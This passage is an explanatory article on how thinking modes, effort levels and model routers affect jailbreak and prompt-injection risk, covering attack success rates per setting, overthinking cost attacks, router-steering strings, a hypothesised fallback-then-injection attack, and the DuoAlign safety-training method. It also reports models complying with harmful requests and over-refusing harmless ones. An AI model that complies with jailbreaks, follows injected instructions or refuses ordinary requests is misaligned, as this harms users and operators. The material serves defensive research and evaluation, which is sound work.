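# Thinking modes and reasoning budgets as targets of attack on AI models

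## How reasoning is switched on, set and limited

Thinking modes control whether an AI language model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and reasoning budgets control roughly how much it writes. Companies that sell access to models offer these settings mainly to save money and time, since a proof might need pages of reasoning but sorting an email into a folder does not. Attackers are interested in these settings because changing how a model reasons can also change which requests it carries out, whose instructions it follows and how much it costs to run.

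A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including the instructions, the question and the model's own output so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before its answer. The model's answer continues from the trace, so a calculation done or an error caught in the trace carries over into the answer. Anyone who can lengthen, suppress or tamper with the trace therefore has some influence over the answer.

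Customers often see little of a model's reasoning trace. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers instead receive a summary written by a second model or, by default on many current models, an empty field. OpenAI also leaves the reasoning text of its GPT models out of the response. Both companies bill the hidden tokens as output, because the provider's hardware has to generate them just as it generates visible ones. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response. It says the number usually ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem, so hidden reasoning may be the largest item on a customer's bill.

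### The controls

A developer (anyone who writes software that calls a model) normally uses the model through an API (application programming interface). The software sends the provider a request containing the text for the model and a few settings, and the provider sends back the output.

The simplest setting is an on/off switch, whose position is called the thinking mode. A hybrid-thinking model is one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that can answer with thinking on or off. Claude Haiku 5.5 thinks by default, but developers can turn thinking off when effort is set to high or lower. In GPT models that allow it, such as GPT-5.5, they do so by setting effort to "none", and in Gemini 2.5 Flash by setting the thinking budget to zero. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the switch in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which are open-weight, meaning anyone can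 download and run them. Users append /think or /no_think to the question. Several of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, no longer have an off setting.

Turning thinking on allows Claude to reason but does not guarantee that it will. Claude's current thinking is adaptive, so a simple question may get no reasoning. Reasoning can also be absent when no one has turned it off. If a developer changes the thinking setting partway through an exchange in which Claude is using tools (outside functions such as a web search), Anthropic runs that request without thinking and returns no error. On models that let a developer force a tool call, the forced response starts with the call and contains no thinking.

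An effort level is a named setting that guides how much a model reasons without fixing an amount. Claude Fable 5.2 has five, from low to max. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low, almost always thinks at high, and has no constraint on depth at max. GPT models accept some subset of seven values. Google calls these settings "thinking levels". *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) lists four for that model.

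These levels influence how much a model reasons but don't cap it. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Claude will still think about a hard enough problem at low effort, though less than it would at a higher level. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) also presents Google's levels as relative guidelines with no guaranteed token count. On Claude, this is partly because the effort value is added to the prompt, and nothing in it counts tokens or stops the output.

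The effort level affects Claude's actions as well as the length of its reasoning. At lower levels Claude makes fewer tool calls, and Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early. A developer can accidentally lower the effort level by upgrading the model. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so an application that doesn't set the effort level drops from high to medium when its developer switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

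A token budget allots a number of tokens to reasoning alone, but it is often no firmer than an effort level. Gemini 2.5 Pro takes a budget between 128 and 32,768 tokens, but Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls this a soft limit and tells developers to expect some variation in the total. Claude Haiku 4.5 also takes a budget, and according to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, Claude may leave part of a large one unspent. Numeric budgets are also being phased out. Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026) reports that requests to that model fail if they include a thinking budget.

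The only strict control is the output cap, a hard limit on all generated tokens, including reasoning. Generation stops when the count reaches the cap. Claude's version is called max_tokens and OpenAI's is called max_output_tokens. OpenAI warns that a model may use up the whole allowance before it writes any visible text, in which case the customer pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no answer. The company suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when a developer starts experimenting. For agentic coding on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic recommends setting the cap to 128,000, the most the model allows. The cap has to be far higher than an ordinary request needs, because one low enough to stop waste would also cut off legitimate hard work.

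The last control is the wording of the prompt. Anthropic tells developers that one plain sentence can raise or suppress Claude's thinking, either in the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation) or in a single user message. It suggests that agent software add an encouraging sentence at planning steps and a suppressing one at routine confirmations. It also cautions that the effect can depend on the exact phrasing, and that less thinking may mean worse answers on tasks that need it. This matters for security because the sentence changes none of the request's settings, so a log of modes, effort levels and caps would look the same with or without it. In Qwen3 there is almost no distinction between a setting and wording, since the switch is itself a piece of text in the prompt.

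### What "off" leaves behind

Turning thinking off does not reliably stop a model from reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off on AIME24 (problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition), MATH500 (a larger set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). As a comparison, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. The table gives average output length and accuracy.

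| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 11,394 tokens, 63% | 4,062 tokens, 24% | 1,729 tokens, 7% |
| MATH500 | 4,384 tokens, 93% | 958 tokens, 83% | 703 tokens, 60% |
| GPQA | 7,451 tokens, 59% | 1,365 tokens, 48% | 775 tokens, 30% |

On AIME24, switching thinking off cuts Qwen3's output by almost two thirds and its correct answers by well over half. The remaining output is still more than twice as long as that of the older Qwen2.5. Across the AIME24 responses, it also contains 184 words such as "wait" and "hmm" that mark a model going back over its own work, while Qwen2.5's output contains none. The block reserved for the trace is empty, and the reasoning appears in the visible answer instead. Wang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B to judge responses from three sizes of Qwen3, and it detected this kind of reasoning in 92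 to 100 per cent of those written with thinking off.

That last figure probably overstates how much reasoning leaks through when thinking is off. The paper's sample question asks the model to reason step by step, so some of the visible reasoning is just the model following the prompt. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 also differ in much more than the presence of a switch. A second experiment gives a fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues trained several versions of one base model on 80,000 examples each. With thinking off, the hybrid version averaged 2,971 tokens on MATH500, while a version that had never seen a reasoning trace averaged 430. On AIME24 the averages were much closer, at 854 and 583 tokens, with a single reflection word in the whole set. Reasoning does leak through, but the amount varies a good deal from one test to another.

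Training also affects how much reasoning leaks into answers when thinking is off. Leakage fell when the researchers used more data, drew the thinking and non-thinking examples from different questions, raised the share of non-thinking examples somewhat, and taught the model to reason before teaching it to switch modes. Together, these changes cut MATH500 output with thinking off from 1,085 tokens to 585, and occurrences of "wait" from 5,917 to 522. *Path-Lock Expert*, by an overlapping team, gives each mode its own copy of part of the network. On AIME24, a Qwen3-4B model built this way used about one reflection word in every three answers, compared with about six per answer under the earlier recipe.

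All of these are small models, of 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the tests are mostly in mathematics and science. The problem is not limited to Qwen, as Google Cloud cautions that Gemini 2.5 Flash might still output reasoning-style text when its budget is set to zero. An experiment that compares a model with thinking on and off is therefore usually comparing more reasoning with less. A monitor that reads only the trace will find an empty block and miss any reasoning that has moved into the answer.

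### Who can reach the controls, and what attackers want

A developer can use every control the provider offers, and an attacker can become a developer just by opening an API account. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has even more control. They decide all the text the model sees, including any prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's output for it to continue. They can also remove external safeguards, which are the classifiers and filters that run outside the model and check its inputs or outputs.

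The application determines which reasoning settings an end user can change. Users used to have very little control, but consumer products now let them set the reasoning level directly. GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026) describes a choice of Low, Medium and High in the Gemini app. Users can also always try to steer reasoning through the wording of their messages.

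Someone who writes a document that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, cannot change the model's settings, but their text may still influence its reasoning. Anthropic writes that Claude's thinking depends on the complexity of the input, so a document could plausibly draw out more reasoning just by containing something difficult, without any instruction. This is an inference, because Anthropic's guidance on wording concerns developers and users, and a well-trained model ought to give a stranger's text less weight.

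All of these controls depend on how the model was trained or later altered. The experiments on Qwen show that the choice of training examples affects how reliably the "off" setting stops the model from reasoning. Someone who modifies an open-weight model and republishes it could deliberately choose examples that change when the model reasons and for how long. A developer who downloads the altered copy would still see all the usual settings, but the model would no longer respond to them as expected.

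Attackers have three kinds of goals. One is to obtain forbidden content, such as working instructions for a weapon. They usually do this with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request it is trained to refuse. The attacker in this case is typically the user or the developer, who can try different thinking modes until something works. Defenders may be tempted to make the model refuse more requests of every kind, but this leads to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A low rate of successful jailbreaks therefore means little without the over-refusal rate.

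Attackers also aim to hijack a model's actions. Many models now work as agents, which read files, browse the web and send messages on someone's behalf. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The victim is the user, and the attacker, who only wrote the material, usually cannot choose the agent's thinking mode or effort level.

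The remaining aim is to increase cost or delay. An overthinking attack uses an input or a tampered model to make reasoning far longer than the task needs. The operator pays for the extra tokens, and other customers may wait longer. The final answer can still be correct and harmless, in which case a content filter has nothing to flag. Researchers measure these attacks by the tokens, seconds or money they add.

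For the other two aims, the standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the unsafe result, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a program or another language model, and a lenient one can count a vague or useless reply as a success. The number of tries matters at least as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 5 per cent success rate, an attacker who tries twenty times has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a request that fails once for a good reason tends to fail again. Published figures include both the success rate per attempt and the success rate per request after many attempts, which are different quantities.

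## Why a model is only as safe as its weakest setting

An attacker with an API account can send the same forbidden request with thinking off, with thinking on and at each effort level, then keep any unsafe answer. A safety score measured at one setting, or averaged over several, can therefore badly understate the attacker's chance of success.

Suppose researchers send N harmful requests to a model, once each in every one of M settings. Let u(x, s) equal 1 if request x gets an unsafe answer in setting s, and 0 if not. The same results give three different attack success rates:

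- The average rate, (1/M) Σₛ (1/N) Σₓ u(x, s), is the mean of the settings' success rates.
- The worst-setting rate, maxₛ (1/N) Σₓ u(x, s), is the success rate in the single least safe setting.
- The any-setting rate, (1/N) Σₓ maxₛ u(x, s), is the share of requests that get an unsafe answer in at least one setting.

The any-setting rate is never below the worst-setting rate. An attacker who tries every setting also tries the worst one, so they succeed on every request that works there and may succeed on others that work only at other settings. The two rates are equal only when no other setting fails on a request that the worst setting handles safely. The average rate can't be higher than either, because an average never exceeds the largest value in it.

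Researchers who test image classifiers met this problem years ago, when they began using several attacks on one model. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example with two test inputs and two attacks. Each attack fools the model on a different input, so each has a success rate of 50 per cent, but an attacker who tries both succeeds every time. With n inputs and n attacks that each work on a different input, the best single attack succeeds at a rate of 1/n and the combination at 100 per cent. The same arithmetic applies if an attacker switches between thinking modes instead of attacks.

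Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define both an average success rate across attacks and the rate for an attacker who picks the most effective option for each input. They consider the average less appropriate for security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends counting success input by input, but adds that the most effective single attack often succeeds almost as much as all the attacks combined. Evaluators therefore need to measure how much an attacker gains by trying every setting.

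Using the any-setting rate also assumes that the attacker can make several attempts and see which one worked. Anyone running an open-weight model can do that without limit. Attackers on a hosted service may get fewer attempts because, as Goodfellow points out, the operator might ban an account that seems to be testing attacks. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually can't choose the victim's setting, so the relevant figure is the success rate in that setting. Across many victims, this becomes an average weighted by how common each setting is, so an average can be the right measure for injections even though it is the wrong one for jailbreaks.

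An attacker who tries five settings also gets five attempts, and some of the benefit comes from the extra attempts. To isolate the effect of the settings, a tester would have to compare one attempt in each setting with five attempts in the weakest setting.

### Measuring both modes of one model

Direct measurements for thinking modes appeared in November 2026 in *One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested three small hybrid-thinking models: Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba, and Gemma-4-E4B from Google. (This is a different team from the Wang, Yang and colleagues who studied leaked reasoning in Qwen3.) All three are vision-language models, which take images as well as text. This gives an attacker more options, because the harmful part of a request can be in the image, in the text or only in the combination of the two.

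The harmful requests came from USB, a benchmark that merges 13 earlier safety datasets. The researchers drew 1,536 requests from its base set and 384 from its hard set, spread evenly over 16 categories and four types of image-and-text pairing. Each model answered every request once with thinking on and once with it off, and GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judged whether each final answer was unsafe. The researchers measured over-refusal with MOSSBench, a collection of harmless requests that look suspicious, and GPT-6 Luna judged whether the model had refused.

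On the hard set, all three models were less safe with thinking on. Their attack success rates rose by 14.3 percentage points for Gemma-4-E4B, 19.7 for Qwen3.5-4B and 21.8 for Qwen3.5-9B. Between 24.7 and 30.8 per cent of the harmful requests got a safe answer in one mode and an unsafe one in the other. These shares are larger than the differences in attack success rate because some requests got a safe answer only with thinking on, which partly offsets those that got one only with thinking off.

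The table splits the hard set by outcome, then gives the three rates defined above. Some entries are sums or differences of published figures, so their last digit is approximate.

| Hard set | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in both modes | 40.5% | 41.3% | 44.5% |
| Unsafe only with thinking on | 24.5% | 26.4% | 19.5% |
| Unsafe only with thinking off | 4.7% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
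| Unsafe in both modes | 30.3% | 27.9% | 30.8% |
| Average rate | 44.9% | 43.3% | 43.2% |
| Worst-setting rate (thinking on) | 54.8% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Any-setting rate | 59.5% | 58.7% | 55.5% |

Qwen3.5-4B gives safe answers in both modes, thinking on and thinking off, on 40.5 per cent of the hard requests, so an attacker who tries each mode once succeeds on the other 59.5 per cent. A developer who tested the model only with thinking off would have measured an attack success rate of about 35 per cent.

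Most of that difference comes from picking the right mode. Switching from thinking off to thinking on raises the attacker's success rate from 35 to 55 per cent, and trying both adds only about 5 points more. The other two models show the same pattern, consistent with the earlier observation that the strongest single attack often does nearly as well as the combination. Someone who can test only one mode would find most of the danger by choosing the weaker one, but would have to know in advance which one that is.

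Some of the disagreement must be due to chance, since the model answered each request only once in each mode, and a repeat in the same mode would also have produced some different outcomes. But chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers of failures in each direction, and failures that occurred only with thinking on were 3.8 to 5.9 times as common as those that occurred only with it off. With 384 requests, the 19.7-point gap for Qwen3.5-4B has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so it is clearly real. Only about 18 requests (4.7 per cent) failed only with thinking off, and many of those failures could be due to chance.

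The gaps were smaller on the base set, at 12.0 points for both Qwen models and 5.6 for Gemma. An attacker who tried both modes would still have succeeded on 35 to 38 per cent of the requests in that set.

The models also refused more harmless requests with thinking off. Calculated from the scores that Wang and colleagues report for each mode, the three models' refusal rates on MOSSBench were roughly 13 to 16 per cent with thinking off and only 2 to 6 per cent with it on. Some of the extra safety therefore probably comes from the models being quicker to refuse anything that looks suspicious. This does not change the attacker's advantage, but a developer who switches thinking off for safety should expect more complaints from ordinary users.

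### Scoring the modes together

Wang and colleagues propose several measures that treat the two modes as one system. The Dual-Mode Safe Rate is the share of harmful requests that get a safe answer in both modes, which is 100 per cent minus the any-setting rate. The Dual-Mode Answer Rate is the share of harmless requests that neither mode refuses. They combine the two rates with a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low whenever either rate is low. A model that refused everything would score 100 on safety and 0 on answering, so its harmonic mean would be 0. Qwen3.5-4B scores 40.5 on safety and 86.5 on answering, for a harmonic mean of about 55.

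Worst-Mode Balance is the lower of a model's two scores, one with thinking on and one with thinking off. Each score is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests handled safely and the share of harmless requests answered. On the hard set, Qwen3.5-4B gets 74.4 with thinking off and 61.5 with thinking on, so its Worst-Mode Balance is 61.5. The result can't rise much if a developer improves only the safer mode.

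The last measure, the Full-Trace rate, covers harm in the reasoning. A model may work out something dangerous in its trace and then refuse in its answer, but the refusal doesn't protect anyone if the user can read the trace. So the judge reads the trace and the answer together and decides whether any of it is unsafe.

On the hard set, the Full-Trace rates for the unmodified models were 54.6, 56.1 and 52.1 per cent, within about 2 points of the rates for the final answers alone. Harmful traces behind safe answers do occur, but most of the harm on these requests was already visible in the answers. A judge reading a long trace might overlook something it would have flagged in a short answer, which would hide some of the difference.

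### How DuoAlign trains the two modes

Safety training for vision-language models has mostly targeted models that only answer directly or only reason, rather than models that can do both. Wang and colleagues' remedy, DuoAlign, trains both modes at once and uses the thinking-off mode as a reference for the thinking-on mode. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well.

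DuoAlign builds on GRPO, a method that samples several responses to the same input and calculates each one's "advantage" by comparing its reward with the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that input.

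In paired sampling, the model writes four responses to each training input with thinking on and four with thinking off. This lets the researchers compare the two modes on the same request at the same stage of training.

**Separate scores for trace and answer.** A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, judges each response. For a harmful request, an unsafe answer gets −1 and a safe one gets 0.6, whether it is a refusal or a careful reply. With thinking on, each response also gets a trace score, which equals the answer score minus 1 if anything in the trace or answer is unsafe, with a minimum of −1. If nothing is unsafe, the two scores are the same. A safe answer that follows harmful reasoning gets 0.6 for the answer and −0.4 for the trace. Training applies the trace score to the trace's tokens and the answer score to the answer's tokens, so it can discourage the harmful reasoning without discouraging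 the safe answer.

**Correction by the safer mode.** A response with reward r first gets an ordinary advantage within its own mode:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average reward in that mode and σ is the standard deviation of the answer rewards across both modes, with a minimum of 0.1. If the average with thinking off, μ_off, is higher than the average with thinking on, each thinking-on response also receives a cross-mode term:

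0.5 × (r − μ_off) / σ

The method treats the trace scores the same way. Its correction works in only one direction. When thinking off is the weaker mode, the method gives the thinking-off responses more weight in the update but doesn't compare them with the thinking-on responses.

Suppose all four answers with thinking on are unsafe and receive a reward of −1, while all four with thinking off are safe and receive 0.6. Each reward equals the average for its mode, so every ordinary advantage is zero, and the model would learn nothing if the modes were trained separately. The eight rewards average −0.2 and each differs from that average by 0.8, so σ is 0.8. The cross-mode term for every thinking-on answer is then 0.5 × (−1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = −1.0, and training makes all four unsafe answers less likely.

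The cross-mode term penalises those four responses, but the model has no better one to learn from until it produces a safe answer with thinking on. If one of the four had been safe, σ would be about 0.77 and the safe answer's advantage about +1.5. Each unsafe answer would get about −0.5 from the comparison within its mode and another −1.0 from the cross-mode term, tripling its penalty.

DuoAlign also adjusts the weight of each mode so that more of the update goes to the weaker one. When the two perform equally, both get a weight of 0.7. When the model gives four unsafe answers with thinking on and four safe ones with thinking off, thinking on gets nearly 0.9 and thinking off about 0.5.

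A model trained only on harmful requests could score well by refusing everything, so half of the 3,000 safety examples are harmless requests on which refusing lowers the reward. The remaining 1,000 training examples are visual mathematics problems and general instructions, included to preserve the model's reasoning and everyday abilities. At the start of each of the two training stages, the researchers drop the harmful requests that the model already handles safely in all eight attempts, since these would provide no useful training signal.

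### What the training changed

DuoAlign made all three models considerably safer, and both modes contributed to the improvement. The table shows results before and after training. The Dual-Mode Answer Rate uses MOSSBench, Worst-Mode Balance uses both MOSSBench and the hard set, and the other rows use only the hard set.

| Before → after DuoAlign | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
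| Dual-Mode Safe Rate | 40.5% → 67.6% | 41.3% → 72.8% | 44.5% → 68.8% |
| Any-setting rate | 59.5% → 32.4% | 58.7% → 27.2% | 55.5% → 31.2% |
| Gap between modes, in points | 19.7 → 2.8 | 21.8 → 3.8 | 14.3 → 3.1 |
| Requests with conflicting outcomes | 29.2% → 18.3% | 30.8% → 16.5% | 24.7% → 16.1% |
| Worst-Mode Balance | 61.5 → 81.3 | 62.3 → 81.0 | 65.0 → 79.3 |
| Full-Trace rate | 54.6% → 26.0% | 56.1% → 24.9% | 52.1% → 28.4% |
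| Dual-Mode Answer Rate | 86.5% → 81.6% | 83.9% → 76.3% | 83.0% → 76.6% |

Even after training, the model gives an unsafe answer to between 27 and 32 per cent of the hard requests when an attacker tries each request once in both modes. That is about half the original rate, but still far too high for a model whose only protection is its own training.

The smaller gap between modes also slightly overstates the improvement. After training, Qwen3.5-4B's two attack success rates are only 2.8 points apart, but the modes still disagree on 18.3 per cent of the requests. The disagreements are now more evenly split, with 10.9 per cent of requests unsafe only with thinking on and 7.4 per cent only with it off, so they mostly cancel out in the difference between the two rates. An attacker who tries both modes now gains about 7 points over using the weaker mode alone, compared with about 5 before training.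 More of this gain is probably due to chance than before, because neither mode is consistently the weaker one any more, but the attacker still benefits from it.

The main drawback is more refusals of harmless requests. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that both modes answer fell by 4.9 to 7.6 percentage points. Most of the new caution seems to be in thinking mode, where the scores imply that refusals of harmless requests rose from 2–6 per cent to 11–16 per cent. On MSSBench, a second over-refusal test, both modes still answered 99 to 100 per cent of requests, so the extra refusals may be limited to requests that look especially risky.

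General ability hardly changed. Average scores across five benchmarks of image understanding moved by 0.2 points or less, except for Gemma with thinking off, which lost 1.2. On MOSSBench, Gemma's reasoning traces were as long as before and those of the two Qwen models were 19 to 30 per cent longer, so the models didn't become safer by reasoning less.

Other methods improved safety more but had worse side effects. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B with VLGuard, an existing set of safety examples, raised its Dual-Mode Safe Rate to 91.7 per cent, but both modes answered only 3.7 per cent of the harmless requests. AdaShield, which adds a defensive prompt without further training, widened the gap between modes from 19.7 to 32.2 points. A defence can therefore improve a model's overall safety while giving an attacker more to gain from choosing the mode.

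The closest competitor was MIRage, another fine-tuning method. On Qwen3.5-4B, 20.4 per cent of the hard requests drew an unsafe answer in at least one mode with MIRage, compared with 32.4 per cent with DuoAlign, but MIRage's model answered only 59.5 per cent of the harmless requests in both modes. DuoAlign has the higher harmonic mean, 74.0 to 68.1, but that measure weights safety and helpfulness equally, and an operator mainly worried about dangerous answers might reasonably prefer MIRage. On Gemma the two methods were nearly tied, though MIRage shortened the models' reasoning and made them somewhat less capable with thinking off.

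Wang and colleagues also removed parts of DuoAlign to see which ones helped. These tests used the last saved version of each Qwen3.5-4B model, so the scores differ slightly from those above. Training only with thinking on gave a harmonic mean of 70.2, against 75.2 for the full method, so fixing the weaker mode alone was not enough. Most of the improvement over training the modes independently came from the shared scale and the adjustable weights, which together added 4.1 points. The cross-mode term, the method's most distinctive idea, added 0.5 points, which could easily be noise on a test of this size.

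All of this evidence comes from small open-weight vision-language models with no external safeguards. The requests came from a fixed benchmark, so no attacker adapted them to the retrained models. The tests covered only thinking on and off, not the effort levels in between. Language models did all the judging. Claude Haiku 5.5, used as a second judge, gave overall results consistent with those of GPT-6 Luna. Neither judge supplied the rewards during training, which lowers the risk that DuoAlign only taught the models to score well with a particular judge, but the two judges can still make the same mistakes.

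The finding that thinking mode is less safe may not hold for other models either. On text-only Qwen3 models, *SafeRBench* (2025) found that the safer mode depends on the model's size. The worst-case argument applies whichever mode is weaker, as long as a provider offers both.

### When the system changes the model

In the cases so far, the attacker chooses the setting, but many products also change the configuration on their own. A router picks a model for each request, and a fallback moves a request to another model when a classifier flags it or the customer reaches a usage limit. If an attacker can influence the choice, the worst-case argument still applies, and the product is about as safe as the weakest model it might use.

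ChatGPT worked this way when GPT-5 launched. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes, such as a request to think hard. Smaller versions took over once the user reached a limit. In OpenAI's tests with known jailbreaks, the fast model gave unsafe answers to 6.6 per cent of prompts about non-violent crime and 5.2 per cent of those about violence, compared with 0.5 and 0.1 per cent for the reasoning model. The faster option was less robust, the reverse of the pattern in the three vision-language models, although OpenAI compared two separate models rather than two modes of one.

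In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) constructed short strings that, when added to any query, made a router send it to the more expensive model. The method worked on open-source and commercial routers, and it raised the operator's costs without reducing the quality of the answers.

An attacker attempting a jailbreak wants the prompt to go to the less safe model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, studied this with four open-source routers that chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B. They used 50 harmful requests, each in its plain form and in four jailbreak versions, for a total of 250 prompts. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4 per cent of the prompts and Mixtral to 76.0 per cent. Without an attack, each router sent about half of the prompts to each model.

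The results varied widely between routers. The table shows the effect of an attack in which the attacker can see the router's scores and adjusts the added text to change them.

| Type of router | Prompts moved from GPT-4o to Mixtral | Jailbreak success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (a learned scoring formula) | 92.4% | 42.8% → 73.4% |
| Similarity to past queries | 44.8% | 45.2% → 58.9% |
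| BERT (a small language classifier) | 23.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 8.7% | 40.4% → 39.5% |

The attack raised jailbreak success almost to the level of Mixtral alone on the first router but achieved nothing on the last. Pushing queries up to the expensive model was generally easier. On the same Llama-based router, the equivalent attack redirected 85.8 per cent of the mathematics questions that would otherwise have gone to Mixtral. Zhang and colleagues suggest that added text, especially garbled text, tends to make a query look more complex, which helps an attacker who wants to raise costs and hinders one who wants a weaker model.

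Another attack, designed for an attacker who knows nothing about the router, raised jailbreak success on the Llama-based router from 40.4 to 50.8 per cent. However, its text was built from queries selected with the help of the four routers under test, so an attacker without access to those routers might not do as well.

These experiments are sound evidence that an attacker can steer some routers, but they don't show how serious the problem is in current products. The models are old, and anyone can download Mixtral and attack it directly. Rerouting helps an attacker only if the weaker model has more knowledge than any model they could run themselves, or has access to something they want, such as a company's files. Zhang and colleagues also cite a press report that a short request for speed redirected a harmful query in GPT-5, but they didn't test GPT-5.

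ChatGPT now relies less on automatic routing. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest subscription, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Users with GPT-6 choose a thinking level themselves. Two kinds of automatic change remain, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT may continue with another model when a user reaches a limit, and business customers have a setting that lets it add thinking when the fastest level is selected. An earlier version of that page told Plus and Pro subscribers that asking ChatGPT to think harder would not change the level, but that it could still switch automatically for safety; the newer version omits both statements.

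When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards send it to Opus 5 instead, which can't give a malicious user as much help, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The worst-case argument so far doesn't account for this difference, because an attack success rate counts every unsafe answer equally. An unsafe answer from a less capable model may do less damage, so a fallback can lower the overall risk even if the second model is somewhat easier to jailbreak.

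Fallback might also let an outsider change someone else's configuration. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including web search results and files, so material the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back. In principle, an attacker could plant dangerous-looking text in a web page to move a victim's assistant to an older model, then try a prompt injection that the older model resists less well. This attack is inferred from how the system works, and no measurement cited here shows that it succeeds. The user would also see a notice of the switch, and can turn off automatic switching so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. On the API, fallback happens only if a developer has set it up.

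## Whether thinking strengthens or weakens refusals

Researchers disagree about whether language models refuse harmful requests more reliably when they think first. Small vision-language models were less safe with thinking on, but GPT-5's reasoning model resisted known jailbreaks better than its fast model. Results for text-only models are just as mixed.

Thinking can strengthen refusals by giving a model room to detect harm before it answers. Instead of relying on a first impression of the request, the model can use its trace to work out what the user might do with the information, recall a rule against providing it or recognise a familiar jailbreak. But the model can also use the trace to justify helping, which can lead to a harmful answer. Both effects occur, and the dispute is over which is more common and whether the trace has much effect on the decision at all.

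### Comparing Qwen3 with itself

The cleanest tests switch thinking on and off in Qwen3 models. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent three Qwen3 models 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of artificially generated jailbreaks. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small model built to detect unsafe text, to judge the answers.

Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, tried four known jailbreak methods on smaller Qwen3 models. One of them, GCG, searches automatically for a string of text that makes a model more likely to comply when appended to a request. Yang counted an output as harmful only if three language models all judged it harmful. The table gives Yang's GCG results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, followed by those of Mao and colleagues.

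| Qwen3 model | Test | Harmful, thinking off | Harmful, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | GCG on HarmBench | 79.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.7B | GCG on HarmBench | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| 4B | GCG on HarmBench | 18.5% | 25.5% |
| 8B | GCG on HarmBench | 13.0% | 26.0% |
| 8B | WildJailbreak | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 32B | WildJailbreak | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Thinking made all of these results worse. The gap for the 14B model is barely larger than chance would explain, even with 2,000 requests, but the gap for the 32B model is clearly real. Results for Yang's other attacks were mostly similar. Across four attacks, four model sizes and two sets of requests, thinking raised the attack success rate in 29 of 32 comparisons, although these may not all be separate measurements because one attack has nearly identical figures on both sets. The main exception was the 1.7B model,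 where thinking improved resistance to an attack that puts examples of compliance in the prompt.

*SafeRBench* reports different results for the same model family. The researchers sent the models 1,128 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, spanning six kinds of harm at three levels of severity. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 3 for harmfulness and again for practicality, and a program looked for refusal phrases. Thinking raised the risk in the 0.6B and 235B models. It lowered the risk in the mid-sized models, which refused more often and gave answers that were less harmful and harder to act on.

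The researchers attribute the last result to an "always-help" tendency, in which a very capable model treats a malicious request as if it had a legitimate purpose. With thinking on, the 235B model explicitly refused only about 20 per cent of the requests, compared with about 70 per cent for a 30B model from the same family. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the two models may also differ in their training.

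### When refusals of harmless requests count too

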